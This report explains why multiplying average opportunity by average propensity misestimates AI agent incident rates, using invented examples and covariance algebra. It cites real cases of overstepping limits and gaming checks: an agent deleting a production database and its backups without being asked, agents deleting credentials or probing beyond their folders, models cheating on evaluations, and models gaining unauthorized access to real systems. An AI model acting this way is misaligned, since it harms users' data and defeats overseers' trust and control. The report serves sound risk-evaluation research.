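# Why multiplying average opportunity by average propensity misestimates the risk from AI agents

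## How an agent's incident rate is split into opportunity and propensity

An AI agent's incident rate is the share of its tasks in which it does a particular harmful thing, such as deleting data that its user wanted to keep. Companies that deploy agents would like to know this rate in advance, as would their insurers and regulators. Serious harms are usually too rare to measure the rate by counting incidents, so evaluators often estimate it from how often the agent's work makes the harmful action possible and how likely the agent is to take the action when it can.

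Here, an agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The paper calls the software that runs this loop the harness. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but a program that reads an error message, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again is.

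### A coding agent and a production database

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The database contained customers' bookings. According to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the database and its backups to get past the problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it did not request confirmation first. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed that the data had been recovered.

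An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on one task, from instruction to finish. A *harmful option* is a harmful action that the agent could take in an episode, whether or not it does. At PocketOS the harmful option was deleting the production database, and the agent took it. Many coding episodes never contain that option. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake on a machine with no route to the database cannot delete it, however badly the agent behaves. In other episodes the agent could delete the database but finishes its job and leaves the data alone. The database is intact in both cases, so the result alone is not enough to tell them apart. The method depends on separating them, because only the second kind of episode is evidence of how the agent acts when it has a harmful option.

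The *opportunity rate* is the share of episodes in which the harmful option is available. The *propensity* is the probability that the agent takes the option when it is available. The *incident rate* is the share of all episodes in which the agent takes it. This use of "incident" is narrower than that in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which includes any event involving an agent's use that directly or indirectly causes harm. An incident counts regardless of what happens afterwards, so the PocketOS episode is included even though the company got its data back.

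For a group of episodes that are all alike, the three rates stand in a simple relation:

incident rate = opportunity rate × propensity

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability. If 10% of such episodes offer the option, and the agent takes it in 5% of those, the agent takes it in 0.5% of all such episodes.

### Why evaluators measure the two factors separately

Suppose the true incident rate is one in a million episodes. A company that reviews 100,000 episodes then has about a 90% chance of finding no incident. When n independent episodes produce no incident, we can rule out only rates above about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For 100,000 episodes, that limit is 30 in a million, thirty times the true rate in this example.

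Bigger records help, but slowly. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months without one alert at its highest severity level. Self-driving cars pose the same difficulty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a statistical difference in severe outcomes.

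The one-in-a-million rate could arise if one episode in a thousand offers the harmful option and the agent takes it once in a thousand offers. The same 100,000 episodes would then contain about 100 opportunities, enough for a usable estimate of the opportunity rate. To estimate the propensity, the evaluator can build test runs that each offer the option instead of waiting for opportunities to occur. Ten thousand such runs should produce about ten cases in which the agent takes it, so she can estimate both rates without observing a real incident.

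Engineers have worked this way for decades, using probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and assign probabilities to them. The method gained prominence during the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI, but warns that a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, the way a power grid can be divided into generators and breakers. Where data are scarce, the paper recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. The warning applies even to a sequence as short as opportunity followed by propensity.

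An analyst estimates the opportunity rate from usage logs by sampling real episodes and checking whether the harmful option was available in each. This is harder than searching for deletions, because an option the agent never took may not appear in the list of its actions. The analyst therefore also needs to know what permissions the agent had and what systems it could reach.

Evaluators measure propensity in staged tests, where they plant an opportunity to do harm. In *PropensityBench* (2025), every scenario gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful one that would also finish the task, but the safe tool returns an error each time the agent calls it. The agent can keep trying the safe tool or switch to the harmful one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses less obvious traps. In one scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a directory of five files, two of which are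 rubbish and one of which is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the credentials.

Their results also show how much a measured propensity depends on the set-up around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. When Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph that stated what the agent had permission to touch, the rate for Claude Code on paired scenarios rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

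### The missing denominators

Public data on AI incidents seldom provide either opportunity or propensity. They record what went wrong, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the occasions when something could have gone wrong. As Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, if reported harms double in a year, that could mean that the systems failed more often, that reporting or detection improved, or that people used the systems twice as much.

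An agent's incident rate is incidents divided by episodes, and its propensity is incidents divided by opportunities. A public report of an incident, such as the PocketOS deletion, doesn't provide either denominator. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the deletion in its AI incident monitor as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). This entry adds one incident to the numerator, but it doesn't include the number of other coding sessions that week in which an agent could have deleted a production database and didn't.

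*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the most careful catalogue of agent failures, does not try to supply the missing deployment counts. It contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events. A generative system itself acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm to a real party. According to the paper, this share mostly reflects the mix of sources and is not a failure rate. Field reports nearly always involve harm, while researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures almost never do. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%. Harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for approval-gated assistants, but without deployment counts nobody can say whether autonomy is the cause.

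Other researchers have tried stand-ins for the missing counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes, it uses GitHub stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to software projects, as a rough guide to how many people have the tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and finds that usage is growing substantially faster. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison has three annual data points, the incident index counts both near-misses and actual harms, and consumer products dominate the usage index although agents in companies are the main concern. The incident counts are also flawed. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so an event that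 stays in the news for months can become several entries.

Santoro makes an exception for cars, since regulators can obtain both crash counts and miles driven. Even these figures don't separate opportunity from propensity. Crashes per mile is something like an incident rate, but it treats a mile on an empty road the same as a mile past a school as children are leaving, so it doesn't show how often the car faced a situation in which it could crash. Counting those opportunities requires records from inside the deployment. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar view about a related split, between the chance of a failure and the chance that the failure does harm, and identifies the private audit data of the organisations that run the systems as the most direct source of the denominators. Public reports are a poor substitute because, as Ezell and colleagues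 point out, voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

### Two averages from two populations

A developer with good logs and a good test suite can measure both factors, but the two measurements will usually describe different populations. The opportunity rate from the logs is an average over episodes, so each kind of work is weighted by its share of the traffic. The propensity from the tests is an average over scenarios, so the weights depend on which scenarios the suite's designers chose to write.

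Benchmark designers choose scenarios with a purpose. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) edits harmless tasks to make them vaguer or give the agent more discretion, with the aim of getting a capable agent to end up causing harm unprompted. Qu and colleagues include a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent falls into fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, wrote one scenario for each pairing of seven industries with five kinds of threat to the agent, such as an imminent shutdown, and ran every scenario 25 times per model. A shutdown threat in a law office therefore counts as much as one in a software company, however often each occurs in real use.

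Evaluations need scenarios that offer a harmful option, because propensity can't be measured without one. But the resulting average is specific to the scenarios in the test suite. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes current evaluations as often using a deliberately skewed selection of possible inputs. Anthropic made a similar point when it called its models' misaligned actions in cybersecurity exercises unlikely in ordinary use. The choice of scenarios would hardly matter if an agent behaved much the same everywhere, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) rejects that as a default assumption, arguing that predicting an agent's behaviour across many situations takes evidence from many situations.

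To keep track of what an average is an average of, statisticians divide the episodes into *strata*. A stratum is a group of episodes that the analyst treats as alike, such as one task type at one permission level. The *mix* is the set of shares of all episodes that fall in each stratum. A *weighted average* multiplies each stratum's value by that stratum's share and adds up the results. With shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and opportunity rates o₁, o₂ and so on:

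average opportunity rate = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + …

The weights can strongly affect a pooled rate. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports how often coding agents go ahead and act on underspecified instructions. One configuration acts in 83.0% of runs, and those built on Anthropic's small Haiku models act in about 48%. The pooled rate is near 65%, weighted towards the first configuration because it contributed more runs.

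Suppose a company uses a coding agent for two kinds of work, and the harmful option is deleting a production database. Routine coding rarely gives the agent a chance to do this, but infrastructure administration (looking after the company's servers and databases) often does. The rest of this report uses this invented example, with figures made up for easy arithmetic.

| Stratum (invented figures) | Share of episodes | Opportunity rate | Propensity |
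|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Infrastructure administration | 5% | 40% | 20% |

In 100,000 episodes, the harmful option arises 950 times in the 95,000 routine coding episodes and 2,000 times in the 5,000 infrastructure administration episodes. The average opportunity rate is therefore 2,950 / 100,000 = 2.95%. Weighting propensity by the same shares of episodes gives an average of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. For the same agent, the average propensity would be 10.5% in a test suite with half its scenarios from each stratum, and 18.1% in a suite with 90% infrastructure scenarios.

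Suppose the evaluator notices the mismatch and reweights her test results to match the company's mix. She now has an average opportunity rate of 2.95% and an average propensity of 1.95%, both correctly computed over the same episodes. Can she multiply them to get the incident rate?

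## What the product of two averages leaves out

Multiplying the two averages underestimates the risk. The product is 2.95% × 1.95% = 0.0575%, or about 575 incidents per million episodes. But in a million episodes, the agent has the harmful option 9,500 times in routine coding and takes it in 1% of those cases, which makes 95 incidents. In infrastructure work, it has the option 20,000 times and takes it in 20% of those cases, which makes 4,000. The true rate is therefore 4,095 per million, 7.1 times the estimate.

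Both averages are correct, but averaging each factor separately hides that one small group of episodes is high on both. An infrastructure episode is 40 times as likely as a routine one to offer the option, and the agent is 20 times as likely to take the option when it is offered. Infrastructure episodes make up 5% of the work and produce 98% of the incidents.

### The missing term

*Covariance* measures how much two quantities vary together. To calculate it here, we subtract the average opportunity rate from each episode's rate and the average propensity from each episode's propensity, multiply the two differences, and take the mean of these products over all episodes. The covariance is positive if episodes with above-average opportunity tend to have above-average propensity, and negative if they tend to have below-average propensity.

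A few lines of algebra show that the covariance is exactly what the evaluator's estimate lacks. Write ō for the average opportunity rate and d for one episode's deviation from it, so that the episode's own rate is ō + d. Write its propensity in the same way as p̄ + e. The probability of an incident in that episode is then

(ō + d)(p̄ + e) = ōp̄ + ōe + p̄d + de

Now average over all episodes. Deviations from an average always cancel, so the two middle terms disappear, and the mean of de is the covariance by definition. What remains is

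incident rate = average opportunity rate × average propensity + covariance

In the example, infrastructure episodes are 37.05 percentage points above the average opportunity rate and 18.05 points above the average propensity. Multiplying these deviations and weighting the result by the episodes' 5% share gives 3,344 per million. Routine episodes are slightly below both averages, so the product of their deviations is also positive and adds another 176 per million. The sum, 3,520 per million, is the covariance. It equals the gap between the product of the averages (575 per million) and the true incident rate (4,095 per million), which is called the *heterogeneity bias*.

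In *The Fallacy of Averages*, Welsh, Peterson and Altmann (1988) derived this identity for biologists and suggested that ignoring it was perhaps the most widespread statistical error in their field. They admitted that two of the three of them had made the error. They partly blamed the habit of checking a calculation by its units. A biologist multiplies chicks per clutch by clutches per lifetime, sees the clutches cancel, and trusts the answer. That works for one bird, but multiplying the averages gives the right answer for the average bird only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. The agent calculation looks right for the same reason, since opportunities per episode times incidents per opportunity gives incidents per episode.

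Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the risk. Suppose the company's instructions contain stern warnings about production servers and none about anything else, so that the agent's propensity is 1% in infrastructure work and 20% in routine coding, while the opportunity rates stay the same. The average propensity is now 19.05%, and the product of averages is about 5,620 incidents per million. The true figure is 2,100, of which 1,900 come from routine coding. The evaluator's estimate is 2.7 times too high because the agent is most careful in the work where it has the most opportunity to do harm.

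### What makes the error large

Dividing the identity by the product of averages turns the error into a ratio:

true rate / product of averages = 1 + r × CVₒ × CVₚ

Here r is the correlation between opportunity and propensity across episodes, which is their covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. CVₒ and CVₚ are their *coefficients of variation*, each calculated by dividing the standard deviation (a measure of how far values spread around their average) by the average. A quantity with a coefficient of 0.1 barely varies, while one with a coefficient above 1 is usually low almost everywhere and high in a few places.

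In the original example, CVₒ is 2.88 and CVₚ is 2.12. The correlation is exactly 1 because there are only two strata and the same one is higher on both. The ratio is then 1 + 2.88 × 2.12, or 7.1. After the swap, the correlation is −1, which is just as strong, but the error is smaller. Propensity is now 20% in nearly every episode, so CVₚ falls to 0.22 and the ratio is 0.37. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error, and an analyst also needs to know how unevenly the opportunities and the misbehaviour are spread.

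Rare harms tend to be spread very unevenly. The effect of this unevenness is simple to calculate when two quantities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Welsh and colleagues show that the true mean of their product is then the product of their means multiplied by e raised to the covariance of their logarithms. The table applies this formula to cases where both factors vary equally. "Varies by a factor of 3" means that a value one standard deviation above the median, on the logarithmic scale, is three times the median.

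| Each factor varies by | Ratio at correlation 0.1 | Ratio at correlation 0.3 | Ratio at correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| a factor of 3 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 2.06 |
| a factor of 10 | 1.70 | 4.9 | 24 |

The bottom row is only a rough guide for agents, because the correlations here are between logarithms and a lognormal quantity, unlike a probability, can exceed 100%. Still, a correlation of 0.3 causes only a small error in the top row but a fivefold error in the bottom row.

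### Averaging over opportunities

Multiplying an opportunity rate by a propensity still gives an exact result if the propensity is the *opportunity-weighted propensity*, which is an average over opportunities instead of over episodes or test scenarios.

In the original example, infrastructure work is only 5% of the episodes but supplies 2,000 of every 2,950 opportunities, or 68%. The opportunity-weighted propensity is

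(950 × 1% + 2,000 × 20%) / 2,950 = 13.9%

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 2.95% gives 4,095 per million, with no covariance to add, because the opportunities cancel. Opportunities per episode times incidents per opportunity equals incidents per episode, provided that both rates count the same opportunities. The evaluator's 1.95% was an average over episodes, so routine coding, where the agent seldom has a chance to delete anything, received 95% of the weight.

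An average over episodes also requires a propensity for every episode, including those in which the option never arises, such as when an agent cannot reach the database it might delete. An analyst can estimate what the agent would do if it had access, but an opportunity-weighted average gives these episodes no weight, so she doesn't need that estimate.

Researchers who test agents also have to choose how to average their results. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) splits the rate of harmful action into the probability that a run reaches a resolution and the fraction of resolved runs that are harmful. In one test environment, these are 0.768 and 0.590, and they multiply to the overall harmful-action rate of 0.453. The product matches the overall rate because the paper adds up the counts from all 94 conflicts before dividing, which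 weights each conflict's harmful fraction by its number of resolved runs. Averaging the 94 harmful fractions directly would have given a different product. In another environment, 25 of the conflicts never produced a resolved run, so they have no harmful fraction to average, and the paper's calculation leaves them out without any loss.

Using the average from an unadjusted test suite can make the estimate too low or too high. With the 10.5% average from the suite split evenly between the two kinds of work, the product is about 3,100 incidents per million, which is 24% too low. With the 18.1% average from the suite of 90% infrastructure scenarios, it is about 5,340, which is 30% too high. So the estimate can be too high even when opportunity and propensity rise together, if dangerous work makes up a larger share of the suite than of the opportunities. The estimate would be correct only if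 infrastructure scenarios made up 68% of the suite, matching their share of opportunities.

Reweighting the test results to match the company's episodes made the evaluator's estimate worse. It came out 86% too low, whereas the unadjusted half-and-half suite would have given an estimate 24% too low. Test designers tend to write scenarios about risky work, and opportunities tend to arise in risky work, so an unadjusted suite may be nearer the right weights than one adjusted to match ordinary traffic. But it would be near them by luck, and the evaluator can't know how near without counting where the opportunities arise.

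### Limits when the pairing is unknown

Sometimes an analyst has both sets of measurements but can't match them up. Her logs might sort episodes by permission level while her tests sort scenarios by kind of harm. She can still work out the highest and lowest possible incident rates.

Knowing only the two averages puts loose limits on the incident rate. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the limits for two events with probabilities a and b. The probability that both happen is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Here, the two events are that an episode offers the harmful option and that the agent would take it if offered. With averages of 2.95% and 1.95%, the incident rate could be anything from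 zero to 19,500 per million.

Knowing how opportunity and propensity are each distributed greatly narrows the range of possible incident rates. Suppose the analyst knows that 5% of episodes have an opportunity rate of 40% and the rest 1%, and that 5% have a propensity of 20% and the rest 1%, but not whether these are the same 5%. The incident rate is highest if they are. To see why, suppose two equally large groups of episodes have opportunity rates o₁ > o₂, and one group has propensity p₁ and the other p₂, with p₁ > p₂. If the group with the higher opportunity rate also has the higher propensity, the number of incidents is proportional to o₁p₁ + o₂p₂. If the propensities are swapped, it is proportional to o₁p₂ + o₂p₁, which is smaller by (o₁ − o₂)(p₁ − p₂). The incident rate is therefore highest when the episodes with the most opportunity also have the highest propensity, and lowest when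 they have the lowest propensity.

The maximum here is 4,095 per million, which is the actual rate in the example. For the minimum, the 5% of episodes with many opportunities must all have the low propensity, and the high propensity must fall on a different 5%:

| Episodes (invented figures) | Opportunity rate | Propensity | Incidents per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 200 |
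| 5% | 1% | 20% | 100 |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 90 |
| Total | | | 390 |

The evaluator's 575 lies between the limits but very near the bottom. With these distributions, the product of averages can be at most 1.5 times too high, yet it can be 7.1 times too low. Both factors are low in most episodes, so most of the work has little risk to lose and a bad pairing has a great deal to add. The correlation itself cannot fall below about −0.05. Ferson and colleagues list the belief that a correlation can always reach −1 among the common myths of risk analysis. (The swapped example produced a larger overestimate because its propensities had a different distribution, with the high value in 95% of episodes.)

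If an analyst has good reason to think that opportunity and propensity rise together, but doesn't know how strongly, she can treat the product of averages as a lower limit. In the example, she could then report a range of 575 to 4,095 per million. That range is wide, but reporting it would keep her from presenting its most optimistic end as her best estimate.

### Several chances in one episode

The examples so far assume that the harmful option arises at most once in an episode. An agent that spends hours on a server may have many chances to delete the database. In that case, the expected number of incidents in an episode differs from the probability of at least one.

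Suppose an episode offers five chances to delete something and the agent takes each with probability 20%, independently of the others. The expected number of deletions is 5 × 20% = 1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The incident rate depends on the second figure because it counts episodes with at least one deletion, though an insurer that pays for each deletion would need the first. When the propensity per chance is small, the two figures are nearly equal. Five chances at 0.1% each give 0.500 expected deletions per hundred episodes and a 0.499% probability of at least one deletion in an episode.

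*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the probability of harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the hazard at each step and T is the number of steps before review. The paper describes this probability as rising more than proportionally with T when h is small, but under the formula it rises less than proportionally. If the probability over T steps is q, the probability over 2T steps is 2q − q², slightly less than double. Longer unsupervised runs are riskier, but under this formula the risk per step doesn't grow.

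The formula also assumes that every agent has the same hazard, which can be badly wrong. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 tasks each. The agents probed beyond their own folders in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, or 18%. Only 72 agents (36%) accounted for all of this probing, and they did it in about nine of their 18 tasks on average. If every agent had an independent 18% chance of probing on each task, about 97% of them would have done it at least once.

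The expected number of probes per agent, 3.2, is correct however the probes are distributed, but the calculated chance of at least one probe is wrong because it comes from putting an average propensity into a nonlinear formula. So when an episode can offer several chances, an evaluator has two sound options. She can count chances, average the propensity over them, and report expected incidents. Or she can build test episodes with a realistic number of chances and measure how often the agent takes at least one, which gives her a propensity for the whole episode.

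### How large the error was in older fields

Welsh and colleagues took papers that had calculated such averages correctly and worked out what the shortcut would have given. The errors ranged from almost nothing, for the sex ratios of hamsters, to well over 50%, for how strongly hummingbirds cluster. In a related calculation for rats, the mean of the individual ratios of skeleton mass to body mass was 6.51%, but dividing the mean skeleton mass by the mean body mass gave 5.83%, an error of about 10%. Some of their examples closely resemble the agent problem. An animal may feed faster in patches that hold more food, so multiplying its average feeding rate by its average time per patch can misstate how much it eats.

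Environmental health risk assessors multiply uncertain quantities, such as the concentration of a pollutant in water and the amount that people drink. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) used normal and lognormal variables to look for rules of thumb on when an assessor can safely ignore correlations between such quantities. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, extended this work to uniform and triangular distributions and to division as well as addition and multiplication. Earlier studies had found that correlations had little effect on the main part of the distribution unless both the correlation and the variances were large, and the new combinations behaved similarly. The choice of distribution could matter more than the correlation.

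The lognormal table above is consistent with their claim. Its top row, where the quantities vary by a factor of two, has errors of 5% to 33%. An assessor whose inputs vary that much can often tolerate a modest correlation. An agent evaluator may not be able to if opportunities are absent from most work and plentiful in some of it, because the exception "unless the variances are large" would then apply.

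Ferson and colleagues complain that risk analysts have applied the 1992 result far beyond its scope. They object that real models are often nonlinear, that a single correlation coefficient can't describe a complicated dependence, and that analysts usually care more about extreme outcomes than averages. These objections matter less for an incident rate, which is an average of a simple product, so the covariance accounts for the whole error. They matter more when estimating how bad the worst customer's deployment might be.

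Insurers face the problem when they set premiums, because they usually multiply the number of claims they expect from a policyholder by the expected cost of a claim. Jeong and Valdez explain in *A predictive random effects model of dependent claims* that the insurer charges too little and loses money if frequent claimants also make expensive claims, and charges too much and loses customers if they make cheap ones.

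Garrido, Genest and Schulz (2016), in *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims*, measured the effect by letting the expected cost of a claim depend on the number of claims. They used 799,877 collision cover records from a large Canadian car insurer, 2.36% of which had at least one claim. The average cost per claim was 4,757 Canadian dollars for policyholders with one claim, 4,121 for those with two, and 3,600 for the ten with three. The dependence was statistically clear, but it made almost no difference to the premiums. Allowing for it changed the expected loss by 0.10% on average, and by no more than about 1.6% for any class of policyholder.

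Garrido and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the association. Of the policyholders who claimed at all, 98% claimed only once. The weighting probably helped too, because even the severity model that assumed independence weighted each policyholder's average claim by their number of claims. In effect, the insurer averaged cost over claims, which is like averaging an agent's propensity over opportunities. An evaluator who takes propensity from a test suite doesn't get those weights automatically. Garrido and colleagues also warn that other kinds of insurance could show much larger effects. For example, claims for flooding and blocked sewers tend to be both frequent and expensive in the same neighbourhoods.

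### When the product is good enough

If either factor is nearly constant, the product of averages is nearly exact. If an agent has the same 2% propensity in all its work, the product gives the correct incident rate, however unevenly the opportunities are distributed. When both factors have a coefficient of variation of 0.3, even a perfect correlation between them produces an error of only 9%. An analyst can use logs to check how much opportunity varies before running any tests.

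The product is also exact when the correlation is zero. Welsh and colleagues show that when the two factors are fully independent, multiplying the averages gives a more precise estimate than multiplying the two values for each individual and averaging the results. But even a small correlation can cause a large error when both factors vary a lot. With the spreads in the running example, a correlation of 0.1 would make the true rate 61% higher than the product.

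The bias matters little when the evaluator has too little data to estimate the propensity precisely. If an agent took the harmful option three times in her tests, the 95% confidence interval for its propensity runs from about a fifth of her estimate to almost three times it, so a bias of 20% is small by comparison. With 300 harmful choices, the interval shrinks to about 12% either side of the estimate, and the same bias is larger than the sampling error. More testing reduces the sampling error but not the bias, which comes from using the wrong weights.

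Testing with the wrong harness could distort the estimate more than the sevenfold error in the example. Qu and colleagues found that the same model's rate of out-of-scope actions varied 25-fold between harnesses. The sevenfold error still matters, because it moves the estimate from hundreds of incidents per million to thousands, a change that would show up even in Wisakanto and colleagues' order-of-magnitude bands.

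## Task types where harmful options and willingness rise together

In the invented example, infrastructure work has both a high opportunity rate and a high propensity, for no stated reason. In real work, a single feature of a task can raise both. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a service but forgets to give it the password. The agent looks for another way in and may find a colleague's credentials. The missing password has led the agent to a harmful option and given it a reason to take that option, since otherwise it must report failure. The PocketOS deletion began with a similar obstacle.

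Researchers have studied this mostly through cheating on tests, where an agent scores well using a method that the task's designer prohibited or didn't foresee. Copying an answer from the grader's files does far less damage than deleting a database, but it is a similar kind of choice, and it happens often enough for researchers to count.

### Hard tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, that an agent could do honestly or by taking a shortcut. Every task had a standard version and a hard one, which had more data, tighter limits and extra checks but offered the same shortcuts. Because a shortcut was always available, the share of runs in which an agent took one measures its propensity. OpenAI's o3 took a shortcut in 11.8% of the standard runs and 19.6% of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in the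 standard runs but took one in 1.8% of the hard runs. The rate rose for all 13 models, although Thaman warns that the rises from near zero are not statistically significant individually.

Hard tasks also take longer, which gives the agent more chances to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. If o3 had a fixed chance of cheating at each call, its cheating rate of 11.8% over 12 calls would rise to 1 − 0.882^(23/12), or 21.4%, over 23 calls, slightly more than the 19.6% observed. The same calculation comes within three percentage points of the observed rate for all seven models that cheated in more than 3% of standard runs, so extra length alone could explain their rise. It doesn't work for the six models that cheated in less than 1% of standard runs. For GPT-4o, it predicts 1.7%, but the observed rate was 4.1%. Those models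 seem to have become more willing to cheat at each step. Longer runs and greater willingness per step both raise the propensity per episode.

Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment, with stricter checks and less access to files. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks agents completed barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Restricting file access alone cut the shortcut rate by 37%, presumably by removing options. Stricter checks could also make agents less willing to try shortcuts, so fewer opportunities may not explain the whole drop.

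Difficulty can also remove a harmful option. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings that each offered a way to cheat. Two of the settings used programming problems with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer. A model cheated if its program passed every test, including the faulty one. On average, models cheated more often on easy problems than on hard ones, probably because a model has to solve the rest of the problem to cheat this way, and it often can't solve a hard one. So the effect of difficulty on opportunity depends on how much skill the harmful option requires, since an agent that can't write a working program may still be able to delete a database.

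### Visible scoring code

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one task it cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 might cheat more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there.

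Visible scoring code could raise opportunity, propensity, or both. An agent that can read the code may find ways to cheat that it would have missed, or that would have been impossible, if the code were hidden. It can also see that a high score doesn't require an honest solution, which might make it more willing to cheat.

METR's figures are incident rates, which don't separate opportunity from propensity, but each factor must be at least as large as their product. On RE-Bench, o3 must therefore have had an opportunity to cheat in at least 30% of runs and taken at least 30% of its opportunities. On the task where it cheated every time, both figures must have been 100%. On HCAST, at least one factor must have been much lower. If o3 took 30% of its opportunities there too, it had one in only about 2.3% of runs.

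Whether multiplying averages gives the right incident rate depends on how much of the difference between task types comes from opportunity and how much from propensity. If a tenth of an agent's work resembles RE-Bench and the rest resembles HCAST, the true incident rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.7%, or 3.6%. If only opportunity differs between the two types, the product of averages is also 3.6%. If opportunity and propensity are both about 6.5 times higher on the RE-Bench work, the product of averages is 1.7%, less than half the true rate.

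Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's results for different versions of a prompt. With the original wording, the model cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

Newer models also cheat more on some tasks than on others. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR 2026). When METR discarded the runs with cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, so the model must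 have tried to cheat on every run of those tasks. METR's estimate of the task length the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

At the companies it studied in early 2026, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating. This figure leaves out unsuccessful runs, including those in which an agent tried to cheat and failed, so it isn't an incident rate.

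*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested attempted to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently do so more or less often. In the most striking case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model's attempts to cheat extended beyond AISI's own systems and set off a security alert.

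### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

A set-up error at Anthropic had worse results. Its models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The agent was told it had no internet access, but the error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review in July found six runs in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems, four of them in the same exercise. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, among transcripts the July search had missed. One outside partner had built the environments for all seven.

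The July review covered 141,006 runs, so the six incidents amount to about 43 per million. This rate depends heavily on which runs Anthropic counted. After finding the seventh run, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further cases as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 0.015 per million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because the larger search added many transcripts in which this kind of harm was unlikely or impossible, not because the models' behaviour had changed.

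Neither figure is a propensity, because the 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have obtained internet access, and only some of them may have put a real organisation's systems within reach. The models took the harmful option 10% of the time if 60 runs did so, but 0.1% of the time if 6,000 did.

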